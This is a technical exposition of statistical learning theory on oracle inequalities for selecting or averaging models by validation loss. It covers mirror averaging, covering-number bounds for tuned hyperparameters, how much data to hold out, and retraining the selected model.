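The Bernstein condition, which compares each candidate with the oracle, fails in the coin example. The difference between the two candidates' losses is always 1 or −1, so its second moment is 1, while its mean is only 0.01. The ratio of the two is 100, or √n1 when the coin is adjusted to the sample size. The margin condition, which compares each candidate with the constant prediction 0.505, holds easily. Lecué calls the margin condition "statistical" because it concerns the difficulty of the prediction problem,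 and the Bernstein condition "geometrical" because it depends on where the candidates lie relative to the target and to each other. Adding a single candidate can change the oracle and make the Bernstein condition fail.

The square-root shortfall, √(r* log K/n1), is small compared with the oracle's excess risk, r*, since their ratio is √(log K/(n1 r*)). Mitchell and van de Geer show that the ratio of the selected candidate's excess risk to the oracle's tends to 1 when r* is much larger than log K/n1. In the coin example, the expected shortfall is less than 1% of the oracle's excess risk. Predicting 1/2 gains about 0.245 from going outside the list of candidates and only 0.0016 from avoiding selection errors.

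### Classification errors

The limit also applies to classifiers. Lecué proves in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* that, under the margin condition, every selector has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least order (log K/n)^(γ/(2γ−1)). For selection by validation loss, with or without a small penalty, the lower bound is √(log K/n) for every γ above 1. The margin condition alone is therefore not enough to prove a sharp oracle inequality with a fast remainder for selection by validation loss.

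In the proof, the input consists of K random digits, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, plus an extra digit that is nearly always 1. Classifier j returns the j-th digit. When the extra digit is 1, the correct label is always 1. Otherwise, label 1 is only slightly more likely than label −1, and the digit of one particular classifier slightly affects the probability. The Bayes classifier always outputs 1. The margin condition holds because few inputs have nearly balanced labels, but all 100 candidates are wrong on about half of all inputs and have to be distinguished using the validation sample.

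For classification error, combining candidates instead of selecting one would not improve the worst-case rate. Lecué shows in the same paper that no procedure can achieve a better order than √(log K/n) under this loss. The same holds for the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, which equals 1 minus the product of label and prediction when both lie between −1 and 1. For losses that curve upwards more strongly, combining candidates achieves log K/n.

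### What curvature adds

For squared error, the average of two predictors f and g has a risk of

½R(f) + ½R(g) − ¼E(f − g)².

The last term is the gain from averaging, which grows as the predictors disagree more. In the coin example they always differ by 1, so the average has a risk of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Under absolute error, the candidates still have risks of 0.495 and 0.505, but predicting 1/2 has a risk of 0.5. Absolute error is linear between the two predictions, so a mixture's risk is the weighted average of its parts' risks, a defect that hinge loss shares.

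The gain from averaging offsets the uncertainty about which candidate is better. If two candidates' predictions differ by a root mean square distance D, the noise in comparing them is of order D√a, where a = log K/n1, and averaging them gains D²/4. The noise minus the gain is D√a − D²/4, which is at most a for every D, because the noise is small when the candidates are close together and the gain exceeds it when they are far apart. Subtracting δR offset the noise in the same way, but it increased the leading factor.

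The change from the slow to the fast rate is less abrupt than the theorem suggests. Lecué studies the losses 1 − x + ux², where x is the product of label and prediction and u is positive. Setting u = 0 gives the hinge loss. For any positive u, the remainder is β log K/n, with β = (1 + 2u)²/(2u). When u = 0.01, β is 52, so with K = 100 candidates and n = 10,000 examples the remainder is 0.024. This is no better than the slow rate √(log K/n), which is 0.021.

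### Mirror averaging

The procedure that Juditsky and colleagues study returns a weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. It goes through the validation examples one at a time:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1/K.
2. After each example, candidate k gets a weight proportional to exp(−L_k/β), where L_k is its total loss so far and β is a fixed positive number. The weights always sum to 1.
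3. At the end, the procedure averages the n1 sets of weights that applied just before each example. The final model uses these averaged weights.

The guarantee requires exp(−loss/β) to be a concave function of the prediction. If outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, squared error satisfies this with β = 2. The expected risk of the final model is then at most

R* + β log K/n1.

This inequality is sharp, has a fast remainder, and needs neither a margin nor a Bernstein condition. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the remainder is 0.0009, compared with 0.015 for the basic guarantee.

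The proof tracks a quantity W_i, defined after i examples as −β times the logarithm of the average of exp(−L_k/β) over the K candidates. W_0 is zero. The increase W_i − W_(i−1) equals −β times the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−loss/β) on example i, using the weights held just before that example. By concavity, this weighted average is at most exp(−loss/β) for the mixture's prediction, so the mixture's loss on example i is at most W_i − W_(i−1).

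Adding up these increases shows that the total loss of the successive mixtures is at most the final W. That value is at most the oracle's total loss plus β log K, because the average over K candidates is at least 1/K times the oracle's term. Each mixture depends only on earlier examples, so its expected loss on the next one equals its expected risk. Dividing by n1 then bounds the average expected risk of the n1 mixtures by R* + β log K/n1. Since the loss is convex, the model with the averaged weights has a risk no higher than the mixtures' average risk.

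Juditsky and colleagues sketch this argument, which comes from the theory of predicting arbitrary sequences, and prove more general versions for unbounded losses. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², β = 2σ² + 2H² is enough, where H is the largest distance between any candidate and the true regression function. If σ and H are 1, the remainder for 100 candidates and 10,000 examples is 0.0018. For log loss, exp(−loss) is the probability that the model gave to the outcome, which is linear in the prediction. So β = 1 works although the loss has no upper limit, and the remainder for the same numbers of candidates and examples is 0.0005. If the outcomes have only a finite moment of order s, with s ≥ 2, β has to grow with the sample, and the remainder is of order (log K/n1)^(s/(2+s)), which is the slow rate for s = 2.

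### Good on average, but not on every sample

A simpler rule skips the last step and uses the final weights directly. Rigollet and Tsybakov show that, with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, this rule also has a remainder of β log K/n1 if β is at least 4σ². They derive the weights by minimising the weighted average of the validation losses plus a penalty, which is β/n1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights. Because of the penalty, the solution never puts all the weight on one candidate, as a selector would.

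In the coin example, this rule does well on average but still fails on many samples. With β = 2 and 10,000 outcomes, one prediction nearly always ends up with almost all the weight. If zeros lead by 20, the prediction 1 gets a weight of only 0.00005. Whenever zeros lead by 10 or more, which happens in about 14% of samples, the mixture has a higher risk than the oracle, usually by about 0.01. In another 3% of samples, neither outcome leads by more than 6, and the mixture predicts a value between 0.05 and 0.95. Its risk can then fall as low as 0.25. Averaged over all samples, these gains lower the risk by about 0.0048, three times the 0.0016 added when the mixture favors the worse prediction.

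With a much smaller β, the gains are too rare to make up for the losses. Lecué proves that the rule's expected shortfall is then of order 1/√n1 in the worst case, even for two candidates.

Mirror averaging has a similar weakness. According to Audibert's *Progressive Mixture Rules Are Deviation Suboptimal*, its expected shortfall is of order log K/n1, but for some sets of candidates a bound that holds with high probability cannot be better than order 1/√n1. A selector could not have both properties, because its shortfall is never negative, so a small average rules out frequent large values. A mixture can have a lower risk than the oracle on most samples, and these negative shortfalls offset the large positive ones in the average.

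### Mixing only two candidates

Gaïffas and Lecué prove a guarantee that holds with high probability for a model that combines at most two candidates. Their method splits the validation sample into two halves of n examples each.

The procedure finds the candidate with the lowest loss on the first half of the data and makes it the provisional winner. It then discards every candidate whose loss on that half exceeds the winner's by more than a constant c times the larger of φD and φ². Here D is the root mean square difference between the candidate's predictions and the winner's on that half, and φ is b√((log K + x)/n), where b is a cap on outcomes and predictions and x sets the confidence level. The threshold is larger for candidates whose predictions differ more from the winner's, because comparing their losses is noisier and averaging them with the winner could reduce the loss more.

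On the second half, the method pairs the provisional winner with each survivor and finds the best weighted average of the two. There is a formula for the weight. If g is the winner and f the survivor, the weight on f is

½ + (R̂(g) − R̂(f))/(2D²),

cut off at 0 and 1, where R̂ and D now refer to the second half. The method returns the pair with the lowest loss. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−x), its risk is at most

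R* + C_b(1 + x) log K/n,

where the constant C_b depends only on b. If the noise is sub-Gaussian instead of bounded, the remainder has an additional factor of log n.

For the coin, D is 1, and the formula sets the weight on predicting 1 to the share of ones among the second 5,000 outcomes. The final prediction is that share, which is nearly always within 0.015 of the true probability of a one. Its expected risk is 0.25003, only 0.00005 above that of the best possible prediction.

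Selectors cannot achieve this remainder, so two is the smallest number of candidates that is enough in general. Audibert's "star" algorithm is a related method that needs neither the split nor the threshold. As Lecué describes it, the algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest validation loss, considers every weighted average of that candidate with one other, and returns the average with the lowest loss on the same data. Its remainder is also of order log K/n1 with high probability.

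Lecué shows that minimising the validation loss over all weighted averages of the K candidates can lead to a shortfall of order K/n1 when K is at most √n1. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, K/n1 is 0.01, while (log K)/n1 is about 0.0005. The full set of weighted averages contains good models, but searching all of it makes overfitting more likely. Searching only pairs keeps most of the benefit of averaging with much less overfitting.

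### The price of a mixture

Mirror averaging gives every candidate a nonzero weight, so all 100 models have to run for every prediction. The method of Gaïffas and Lecué reduces this to two models, which still take up to twice the computation of a single model of similar size. Averaging the winners of several splits takes a similar amount of computation.

The methods also need information that plain selection does not. For mirror averaging, β depends on the noise and on the candidates' distance from the unknown truth. The two-candidate method depends on c. Gaïffas and Lecué give its value as 4(1 + 9b) in the bounded case but doubt that this is the best choice. With b = 1, 100 candidates, 5,000 examples in each half and x = 3, the threshold is about 1.6 times D, so large that the first step would rarely discard anything. Gaïffas and Lecué use a constant of 2 in an illustration.

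The team with 100 classifiers has a further difficulty because it measures loss by the number of wrong labels. If the classifiers also output probabilities, the team can mix these and get a sharp, fast guarantee for squared error or log loss, but that guarantee does not carry over to the error rate. The team gains less from mixing if the Bernstein condition holds, for example because one classifier is close to the Bayes classifier. Lecué shows that the classifier with the lowest validation loss then satisfies a sharp oracle inequality with a remainder of order log K/n1, and the team has to run only that one model.

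## Continuous families of candidates and covering numbers

A regularisation strength can be any positive number. Ridge regression with strength λ, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss. If every λ yields a candidate, K is infinite, and so is every bound that contains log K.

Yet penalties of 0.1000 and 0.1001 usually produce almost the same model, with almost the same validation loss and risk. We can therefore pick finitely many representative settings, apply the finite bound to them, and add a term for the distance from any other setting to the nearest representative.

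### Counting the representatives

The *covering number* N(r) of a set is the smallest number of its points needed for every member of the set to lie within distance r of one of them. For penalties between 0 and 1, 50 evenly spaced points are enough when r = 0.01.

With d hyperparameters, suppose that all settings lie in a ball of radius ρ. Enclose the ball in a cube with sides of length 2ρ, and cut this cube into small cubes with diagonal r, whose sides have length r/√d. Then choose one setting from each small cube that contains any. Every other setting shares a small cube with a chosen one, so it lies within r of it. Rounding up at most doubles the number of small cubes along each side, which gives

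N(r) ≤ (4ρ√d/r)^d.

What matters for selection is the distance between losses, not between settings. Write f_λ(z) for the loss on example z of the model trained with setting λ. The loss is *Lipschitz* in the hyperparameters with constant ℓ if

|f_λ(z) − f_λ′(z)| ≤ ℓ · ‖λ − λ′‖

for every example and every pair of settings. With ℓ = 10, moving one hyperparameter by 0.001 changes the loss on any example by at most 0.01. For every setting's loss to be within ε of a representative's loss on every example, it is enough to cover the settings with r = ε/ℓ. Writing N for N(ε/ℓ), we get

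log N ≤ d log(4ℓρ√d/ε),

the same count that Hasson and colleagues use in their appendix.

With four hyperparameters in a ball of radius 1, ℓ = 10, 10,000 validation examples and a precision of ε = 1/n1 = 0.0001, the quantity inside the logarithm is 800,000. Its logarithm is 13.6, so log N is at most about 54, compared with a log K of 4.6 for 100 candidates. The bound on log N depends much more on the number of hyperparameters than on how sensitive the loss is to them. Raising ℓ from 10 to 10,000 increases the bound only from 54 to 82, while doubling the number of hyperparameters more than doubles it.

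### From the representatives to every setting

Suppose that every representative's validation loss lies within t of its risk. Moving from any setting to its nearest representative changes the loss on each example by at most ε. It therefore changes the validation loss by at most ε and the risk by at most ε, since both are averages of such losses. So every setting's validation loss lies within t + 2ε of its risk. The comparison between winner and oracle then limits the shortfall to 2t + 4ε. For losses between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − η,

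R(λ̂) ≤ R* + B√(2 log(2N/η)/n1) + 4ε,

where λ̂ is the setting with the lowest validation loss and R* is now the lowest risk over all settings.

The precision ε appears only in the proof, so we can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. The table uses this value for the four hyperparameters, with B = 1 and η = 0.05.

| Precision ε | Limit on log N | Selection term | Allowance 4ε | Total |
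|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 0.078 | 0.4 | 0.478 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 0.089 | 0.04 | 0.129 |
| 0.001 | 45 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0.103 |
| 0.0001 | 54 | 0.108 | 0.0004 | 0.108 |
| 0.00001 | 64 | 0.116 | 0.00004 | 0.116 |

The smallest total is about two and a half times the 0.041 for 100 candidates. Using a finer cover than necessary raises the total only slightly, because the total depends on N only through its logarithm.

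The same step extends the 2006 oracle inequality, with its leading factor and faster remainder. The lemma behind that inequality has two brackets, which simplify to (1 + δ)R̂(λ) − (1 + 2δ)R(λ) and R(λ) − (1 + δ)R̂(λ). Replacing λ with its nearest representative changes R̂ and R by at most ε each. The first bracket therefore changes by at most (2 + 3δ)ε and the second by at most (2 + δ)ε, which makes 4(1 + δ)ε in total. The maximal inequality for finitely many candidates takes care of the representatives, so

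E R(λ̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ) E R(λ*) + (1 + δ) · (16 log(1 + N)/n1^(1/p)) · S + 4(1 + δ)ε.

Here λ* is the oracle's setting, and S is the supremum from the 2006 theorem. In the fast case (p = 1), a precision of 1/n1 makes the last term of order 1/n1, and the remainder is of order (d log n1)/n1. The bound also holds for excess risk, because subtracting the best predictor's loss from every f_λ leaves the differences between them unchanged.

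### A cover that nobody has to train

In the example, the bound on N at precision 0.0001 is about 4 × 10²³. The representatives are used only in the proof, so no one needs to train them. The selector minimises validation loss over the whole ball.

A team that trains models on an actual grid gets a guarantee relative to the best grid point. With 10 values for each of the four hyperparameters, it has 10,000 candidates, and log K is only 9.2. But if the grid spans the cube around the ball, a setting can lie 0.2 from the nearest grid point, and with ℓ = 10 the Lipschitz assumption allows the two losses to differ by 2. Losses between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the assumption gives no useful limit on how much worse the best grid point is than the best setting in the ball.

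*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* discusses the same trade-off for choosing a threshold. A finer grid comes closer to the best threshold but makes selection slightly noisier. When the loss is Lipschitz in the threshold, the paper obtains a bound that does not depend on the number of grid points.

Hyperparameters can be tuned by continuous optimisation instead of the usual grid search, which trains a model for every value on a grid. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, do this for models that should perform well on every group in the data. One hyperparameter controls how far training may shift weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and others set how large a perturbation of each group's examples the model must withstand. Their method adjusts these hyperparameters during training to lower the validation loss.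 They prove a guarantee comparable to that of exhaustive grid search, without the discretisation error.

Their method also uses the validation loss to fit the network's encoder, which turns inputs into features. Every parameter fitted this way has to be counted in a covering argument. For an encoder with a million weights, the count above would exceed ten million, and the bound would be useless with 10,000 examples. Their main analysis leaves out the encoder, and an appendix extends the analysis to include it.

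The covering bound holds for all settings at once, so an optimiser can use earlier validation losses to decide which setting to try next. But the bound assumes that the optimiser finds the lowest validation loss. If the search stops at a loss ω above the minimum, the limit on the shortfall in the basic version also rises by ω.

### The theorem of Hasson and colleagues

Theorem 5.1 of Hasson and colleagues is an oracle inequality of this kind for any bounded set of hyperparameters and a loss that is Lipschitz in them. As printed, its remainder has n1^(1/p − 1/2) in the denominator instead of n1^(1/p), and its last term is 2((1 + δ)√n1 + 1/√n1)ε. Apart from the logarithm, the remainder shrinks only like 1/√n1 at p = 1, and it does not shrink at all at p = 2.

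The difference comes from a factor of 1/√n1 that the theorem omits. The appendix multiplies deviations by √n1, so Lemma A.1 has a factor of 1/√n1 in front of each maximum. Restoring the factor in the theorem gives n1^(1/p) and, for a finite set of hyperparameters, recovers the rate of van der Vaart and colleagues. In the example with four hyperparameters and p = 1, the coefficient of the Bernstein terms falls from 8.7 to 0.087.

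Two smaller slips affect only constants. The theorem omits the 2006 paper's factor of 1 + δ in front of the remainder. When the appendix compares neighbouring settings, it multiplies part of the change in risk by 1/√n1, but the definition of the deviations requires √n1. With both corrected, the last term is the 4(1 + δ)ε derived above.

The definition of the selector also needs to change. The paper defines the selected setting as the one that minimises the *expected* validation loss. For a fixed setting, this equals the expected risk, so the minimiser would be the oracle, in the sense of the procedure that is best on average. The inequality would then hold without a remainder, but no one could compute the selector. The argument is informative when the selector minimises the *observed* validation loss, as in the 2006 paper.

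The theorem compares the selected setting only with those that have a higher validation loss, including any poor starting points. With observed losses, this restriction is useful because it gives a guarantee even when the optimiser misses the global minimum.

### Two ways to cover a stack of models

Hasson and colleagues developed the theorem for *stacking*, in which a second model, the combiner, learns to combine the predictions of the base models. They divide the training part in two. The base models learn from one portion and predict the outcomes in the other, and the combiner learns from those predictions. They then use the validation part to choose among settings of the combiner's own hyperparameters, such as a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality.

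The guarantee follows by treating the base models and the combiner as a single learning procedure. The 2006 paper assumes that the order of the training examples does not matter, but stacking uses the order to tell the two portions apart. Hasson and colleagues point out that the proof never uses this assumption. To compete with the m base models as well, one adds them to the candidates, and the logarithm becomes log(1 + N + m).

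In *Super Learner*, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007) choose the combination weights by their performance on held-out predictions, so every possible weight vector is a candidate. Their theorem restricts the weights to a grid of at most n^q points, for some fixed q, and assumes bounded outcomes and predictions. It bounds the expected excess risk by 1 + δ times that of the best grid point, plus a remainder of order log n/n for a fixed number of splits. They add that when the combined prediction is Lipschitz in the weights, the result holds for all weights if the grid is fine enough.

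The condition on the grid is less mild than it looks, because q grows with the number of weights. Suppose a stack averages 100 regression models, with all outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1. Under squared error, the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with ℓ = 20. At a precision of 0.0001, log N is at most about 1,590, which corresponds to a q of about 170 when n = 10,000. If the combiner instead learns its weights during training and has four hyperparameters, as in the earlier example, log N is at most 54. If a single combiner with fixed settings competes with the 100 base models, the logarithm is log 102, or about 4.6.

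Hasson and colleagues present this as a significant improvement, and the remainder is much smaller, but the oracle is different. The oracle in *Super Learner* uses the weights with the lowest risk, while the oracle in the later theorem uses the best weights that a combiner actually learned. If the combiner overfits, its bad weights raise the oracle's risk but do not affect the remainder. With a single combiner, the theorem guarantees a good choice between the stack and the base models, but not that the stack's weights are good.

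### Penalised regression

Feng and Simon (2019), in *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation*, ask how many penalties an analyst can tune before overfitting the validation data. A regression might, for example, use one ridge penalty for genetic variables and another for clinical ones. Let r̂ and r* be the mean squared distances from the true regression function, measured at the validation inputs, for the selected model and the oracle. For sub-Gaussian noise, they prove that with high probability

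r̂ ≤ r* + C(a + √(a·r*)), where a is of order d log n/n1.

The logarithm also contains the Lipschitz constant and the range of the penalties. The bound has the same form as the one for finite lists, with d log n in place of log K.

An ordinary linear regression with d coefficients has an error of order d/n, so tuning a penalty adds about as much error as fitting one more coefficient, apart from the logarithm. When the model estimates a whole curve, its error shrinks more slowly than 1/n, and Feng and Simon conclude that the error from tuning becomes negligible in comparison. In one of their examples, the model is a sum of smooth curves, each with its own penalty, and the error per curve is of order n^(−4/5). Because of the logarithm, this takes a large sample: ignoring constants, log n/n drops below n^(−4/5) only when n exceeds about 330,000.

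Applying the theorem requires showing that fitted models are Lipschitz in the penalties. If the penalties are smooth and the penalised training loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount at its minimum, the Lipschitz constant is at most proportional to 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest penalty allowed. If λ_min is n^(−t), this bound grows like a power of n, but its logarithm grows only in proportion to t log n. Lowering λ_min from 10^(−4) to 10^(−8) adds 9.2 to the log covering number for each penalty.

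Penalties with a kink need more care. The lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The set of nonzero coefficients changes at certain values of λ, and the fitted model varies smoothly between them. Feng and Simon show that isolated kinks do not invalidate the analysis, and they apply this result to the elastic net, which adds a small ridge term to the lasso.

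The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one writes the hyperparameter. With one input variable, the ridge coefficient is c/(s + λ), where s is the mean square of the input and c is the mean product of input and outcome. Its slope in λ can be very steep when s and λ are small. But the coefficient is linear in 1/(s + λ), which stays between 0 and 1/s for every λ ≥ 0. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) uses a transformation of this kind to bound the error from choosing one ridge penalty for many related datasets.

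Feng and Simon tested the linear dependence on d in a simulation. The true function was a sum of eight identical sine curves, and they fitted it with 1, 2, 4 or 8 free penalties, using 200 training and 200 validation examples. Since the curves were identical, extra penalties could not help much. Over 40 repetitions, the shortfall grew roughly in proportion to the number of penalties, with a log–log slope of 1.00 (standard error 0.15). This estimate excludes the single-penalty runs, and including them raises the slope to 1.45, so the evidence for proportional growth comes only from 2, 4 and 8 penalties. When the curves had different frequencies, extra penalties reduced the total error because the oracle's error fell faster than the shortfall grew.

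The theorem assumes that the analyst finds the global minimum of the validation loss. Feng and Simon note that this isn't achievable in practice, because validation loss is not convex in the penalties. They ran their own optimiser from three starting points.

Their bound also concerns accuracy at the validation inputs. For fresh inputs, they prove a version for an average of models from several splits. It has a leading factor above 1 and requires control over the tails of the losses, and this control can fail if λ_min shrinks too fast. The version extends a theorem in *Oracle inequalities for cross-validation type procedures* (Lecué and Mitchell, 2012). That paper uses its results to tune the lasso and the parameter β of exponential weights.

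### Covers at every scale

A bound based on a single cover does not use the fact that neighbouring representatives have almost the same losses. *Chaining* uses this similarity by starting with a coarse cover and refining it repeatedly, halving the distance u each time. Any setting's deviation is then the deviation of a coarse representative plus a series of corrections, each from one representative to another closer to the setting.

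A correction at scale u has a standard deviation of at most about u/√n1. The number of different corrections depends on the covering number at that scale, so the largest is of order u√(log N_u/n1), where N_u is the number of representatives needed for a precision of u. Adding up the scales gives an *entropy integral*,

(1/√n1) · ∫ √(log N_u) du.

For the four hyperparameters, the integral from 0 to 1 is about 4.6, regardless of the number of validation examples. The corresponding number for a single cover at precision 1/n1 is √54, or about 7.4, and it grows with n1. Using the integral improves only the rate, because textbook versions of the bound multiply the integral by 12 or more. With 10,000 examples, the resulting bound on the expected largest deviation is at least 0.55, compared with about 0.05 from the single cover.

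Chaining helps more when the hyperparameter is a function, such as a learning rate that can follow any decreasing curve during training. The log covering number at scale u of decreasing functions between 0 and 1 is of order 1/u. If the loss is Lipschitz in the curve, a single cover gives a bound of order n1^(−1/3), while the entropy integral gives 1/√n1. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.046 and 0.01 for n1 = 10,000.

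Feng and Simon use entropy integrals to get a leading factor of 1. Because the selected model has the lowest validation loss, r̂ − r* is at most twice the average product of the noise and the difference between the selected model's and the oracle's predictions. For models whose predictions lie within a root mean square distance D of the oracle's, an entropy integral over that neighbourhood limits this average to order D√a. By the triangle inequality, the selected model has D ≤ √r̂ + √r*, so for some constant c,

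r̂ − r* ≤ c√a · (√r̂ + √r*).

Dividing by √r̂ + √r* gives √r̂ ≤ √r* + c√a, and squaring gives the bound. The proof applies the entropy integral separately to neighbourhoods of doubling size because we don't know in advance how far the selected model is from the oracle.

### When the loss jumps

Classification error is not Lipschitz in the hyperparameters, because a tiny change in a penalty can move the decision boundary past an input and make the loss on that example jump from 0 to 1. The covering argument above therefore doesn't apply to the error rate of the team's classifiers, although it can apply to the squared error of their predicted probabilities.

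For some hyperparameters, we can instead count the different sets of labels that the candidates produce. Suppose the team tunes the score above which a classifier outputs label 1. The 10,000 validation examples have at most 10,000 different scores, so the possible thresholds produce at most 10,001 different sets of labels. A standard argument compares the validation sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. It replaces log K with the logarithm of the number of different sets of labels for both samples together, which is at most log 20,001, or about 9.9.

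*Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) uses a related idea to tune several hyperparameters at once. It considers losses defined piecewise over regions of the hyperparameter space. It bounds the *pseudo-dimension*, the largest number of problem instances whose losses can fall above or below fixed levels in every possible pattern as the hyperparameters vary. Each instance is a whole dataset with its own training and validation parts, so the result concerns settings meant to work across many datasets.

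Squared error with Gaussian noise violates the assumption more mildly. Changing a prediction changes the loss in proportion to the residual, which is unbounded, so no single ℓ works for every example. But the derivation uses only the average change in loss, so ℓ can vary between examples as long as its mean is finite. Feng and Simon's assumption similarly allows the constant to depend on the input and the training data.

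Discrete choices such as architecture are easy to include, because each architecture can have its own cover. With 20 architectures, each with four continuous hyperparameters, the log covering number rises by log 20, from 54 to 57.

Unstable training is a more serious problem. Suppose each step of an optimiser can amplify a small difference between two runs by 1%. Over 10,000 steps, the difference can grow by a factor of 1.01^10,000, which adds about 100 to log ℓ. With four hyperparameters, the log covering number rises by about 400, and the limit on the shortfall with 10,000 examples rises from 0.11 to 0.30. If every setting also gets a fresh random seed, the loss may jump between any two settings, however close, so no cover exists.

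An example in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that a guarantee can then fail completely. The paper's rule goes through a grid of settings in order and selects the first one whose average loss on a sample, after a small correction, is below a target. In the example, the last setting never incurs a loss. The others all have the same risk, which is above the target, and their losses are independent. With a risk of 0.2, a target of 0.1 and 100 examples, each of these bad settings has a 0.23% chance of passing. If there are 100 bad settings, the expected loss of the selected setting is 0.04, well below the target. With 1,000, it is 0.18, and it approaches 0.2 as the grid becomes finer.

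## How much data to hold out, several splits, and retraining the winner

Every bound so far compares the selected model with the best candidate trained on n0 examples. Moving examples from the training part to the validation part shrinks the remainder, but it also leaves less data for training every candidate. The oracle inequalities do not include the effect of this smaller training set, so a team deciding how to split n examples has to account for it separately.

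### The best validation share

Suppose the oracle's excess risk is c/n0 and selection adds L/n1, where L = log K. With c = 100, the first term is roughly the excess risk of a least-squares regression with 100 coefficients and a noise variance of 1. If a share s of the data goes to validation, the total is

(1/n) · (c/(1 − s) + L/s).

The derivative is zero where s/(1 − s) = √(L/c), so the best share is

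s = √L/(√c + √L),

and the total is then (√c + √L)²/n. With 100 candidates, L is 4.6 and the best share is about 18%. For n = 10,000 the total excess risk is 0.0148, compared with 0.01 for someone who knew the best configuration in advance and trained it on everything.

The exact share matters little. Holding out 10% or 30% gives about 0.016, and an equal split gives only 0.021. The best share rises slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 23% for 10,000. It is more sensitive to the constant in the selection term, which the formula sets to 1. If the true constant were 10, the best share would be 40%. The constants in the theorems usually overstate the shortfall, so a team that used them in the formula would probably hold out too much data.

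When excess risk falls more slowly with data, the best share depends on n. If the oracle's excess risk is c/n0^a with a below 1, the best validation size is

n1 = √(L · n0^(1+a)/(a·c)).

This grows more slowly than n0, so the share tends to zero. But if all the candidates have a systematic error that more data cannot remove, the oracle's excess risk r* levels off above zero, and the shortfall can be of order √(r* L/n1). This falls more slowly than c/n0, so most of the data should eventually go to validation. The table shows one example of each case for 100 candidates.

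| Oracle's excess risk | Selection cost | Best share, n = 10,000 | Best share, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/n0 | L/n1 | 18% | 18% |
| 1/√n0 | L/n1 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.1 + 100/n0 | √(0.1 L/n1) | 30% | 62% |

### Retraining the winner on all the data

After selecting a model, many teams train its configuration again on all n examples and deploy the retrained model. In the first row of the table, retraining would lower the oracle's excess risk from 121/n to 100/n.

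The single-split theorem does not cover the retrained model. That model is a different function from the one the team scored and was also fitted to the validation examples, so the team has no unbiased estimate of its risk. Van der Vaart and colleagues mention the retrained model as a possible final estimator, but their theorem bounds the risk of models fitted only to the training part.

More data can make a model worse. One example is least-squares regression with 1,000 independent standard Gaussian inputs, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With fewer examples than inputs, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Its expected excess risk is 0.25 with 792 training examples. If the team adds its 198 validation examples and retrains on all 990, the expected excess risk rises to 1.1, which is worse than the excess risk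 of 1 from always predicting zero. The risk rises because the fit becomes very sensitive to noise when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. Retraining can also lose the winner's advantage when the candidates differ only in their random seed, since a seed that was lucky on one training set need not be lucky on a larger one.

A guarantee for retraining therefore needs an assumption about stability. Suppose that retraining on all the data changes the risk of each configuration by at most ε. The retrained winner's risk is then at most ε above that of the winner the team scored, which the oracle inequality compares with the best candidate trained on n0 examples. That candidate's risk is in turn at most ε above the risk of the best configuration trained on everything. With a leading factor of 1, this gives

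risk of the retrained winner ≤ risk of the best retrained configuration + remainder + 2ε.

If more data never makes the winner worse, the first ε drops out. The second remains, because the best configuration may improve with the extra data. In the first row of the table, the second ε is about 21/n, nearly as large as the 26/n added by selection.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) include the same 2ε term in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*. They study controllers that decide whether a language model should answer a question directly, retrieve evidence first, defer to a stronger model or abstain. They use cross-validation inside the training data to choose among three or four classes of controller, from a single fixed action to rules that depend on the input, and then refit the winning class on more data. Before refitting, the remainder is 4B√(log(2K)/m),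 where B is the largest possible loss, K is the number of classes and m is the size of one inner validation fold.

The theorem treats ε as given, and its remainder is already large for small datasets. On FOLIO, a logical reasoning benchmark with 203 examples in the experiment, five outer and five inner folds would leave about 32 examples in each inner validation fold. The remainder for three classes would then be 0.95B, while the measured losses of the best controllers in the three classes differed by less than 0.04.

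Retraining also changes the best validation share, because a small training part then hurts the final model only if it leads to a worse choice of configuration. *Aggregated Hold-Out* reports simulations in which each dataset had 500 examples of a smooth function of one input. Cross-validation over random splits chose the penalty for a kernel regression, which was then retrained on all 500 examples. Training on about 10% of the data in each split gave the lowest risk, and anything up to 40% did about as well. Training on 80% or 90% estimated the risk better but selected worse penalties.

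### What the 2006 theorem says about several splits

With several splits, the team trains every configuration once per split, averages its validation losses, and selects the single configuration with the lowest average. The theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues covers any splits chosen independently of the observations. These include random splits and V-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into V equal parts and validates on each in turn. The theorem bounds the winner's true risk, averaged over the splits, relative to the oracle's.

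The winning configuration produces a different model on each split. For a convex loss, averaging their predictions gives a single model whose risk is at most the average of their risks, so the theorem's bound applies to it. Lecué and Mitchell prove oracle inequalities for three procedures inspired by cross-validation and aggregation, and for cross-validation itself under convexity assumptions. For the averaged version, they assume a single limit on the complexity of the fitted models that holds for all training data. Very noisy training data can make the family of fitted models much larger, so Feng and Simon let the limit depend on the training data.

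The 2006 proof bounds the deviations for each split separately, using only that split's n1 validation examples, and then averages the bounds, so using several splits does not reduce the remainder. Ten-fold cross-validation on 10,000 examples therefore gets the same remainder as a single split that holds out 1,000, although it validates on all 10,000.

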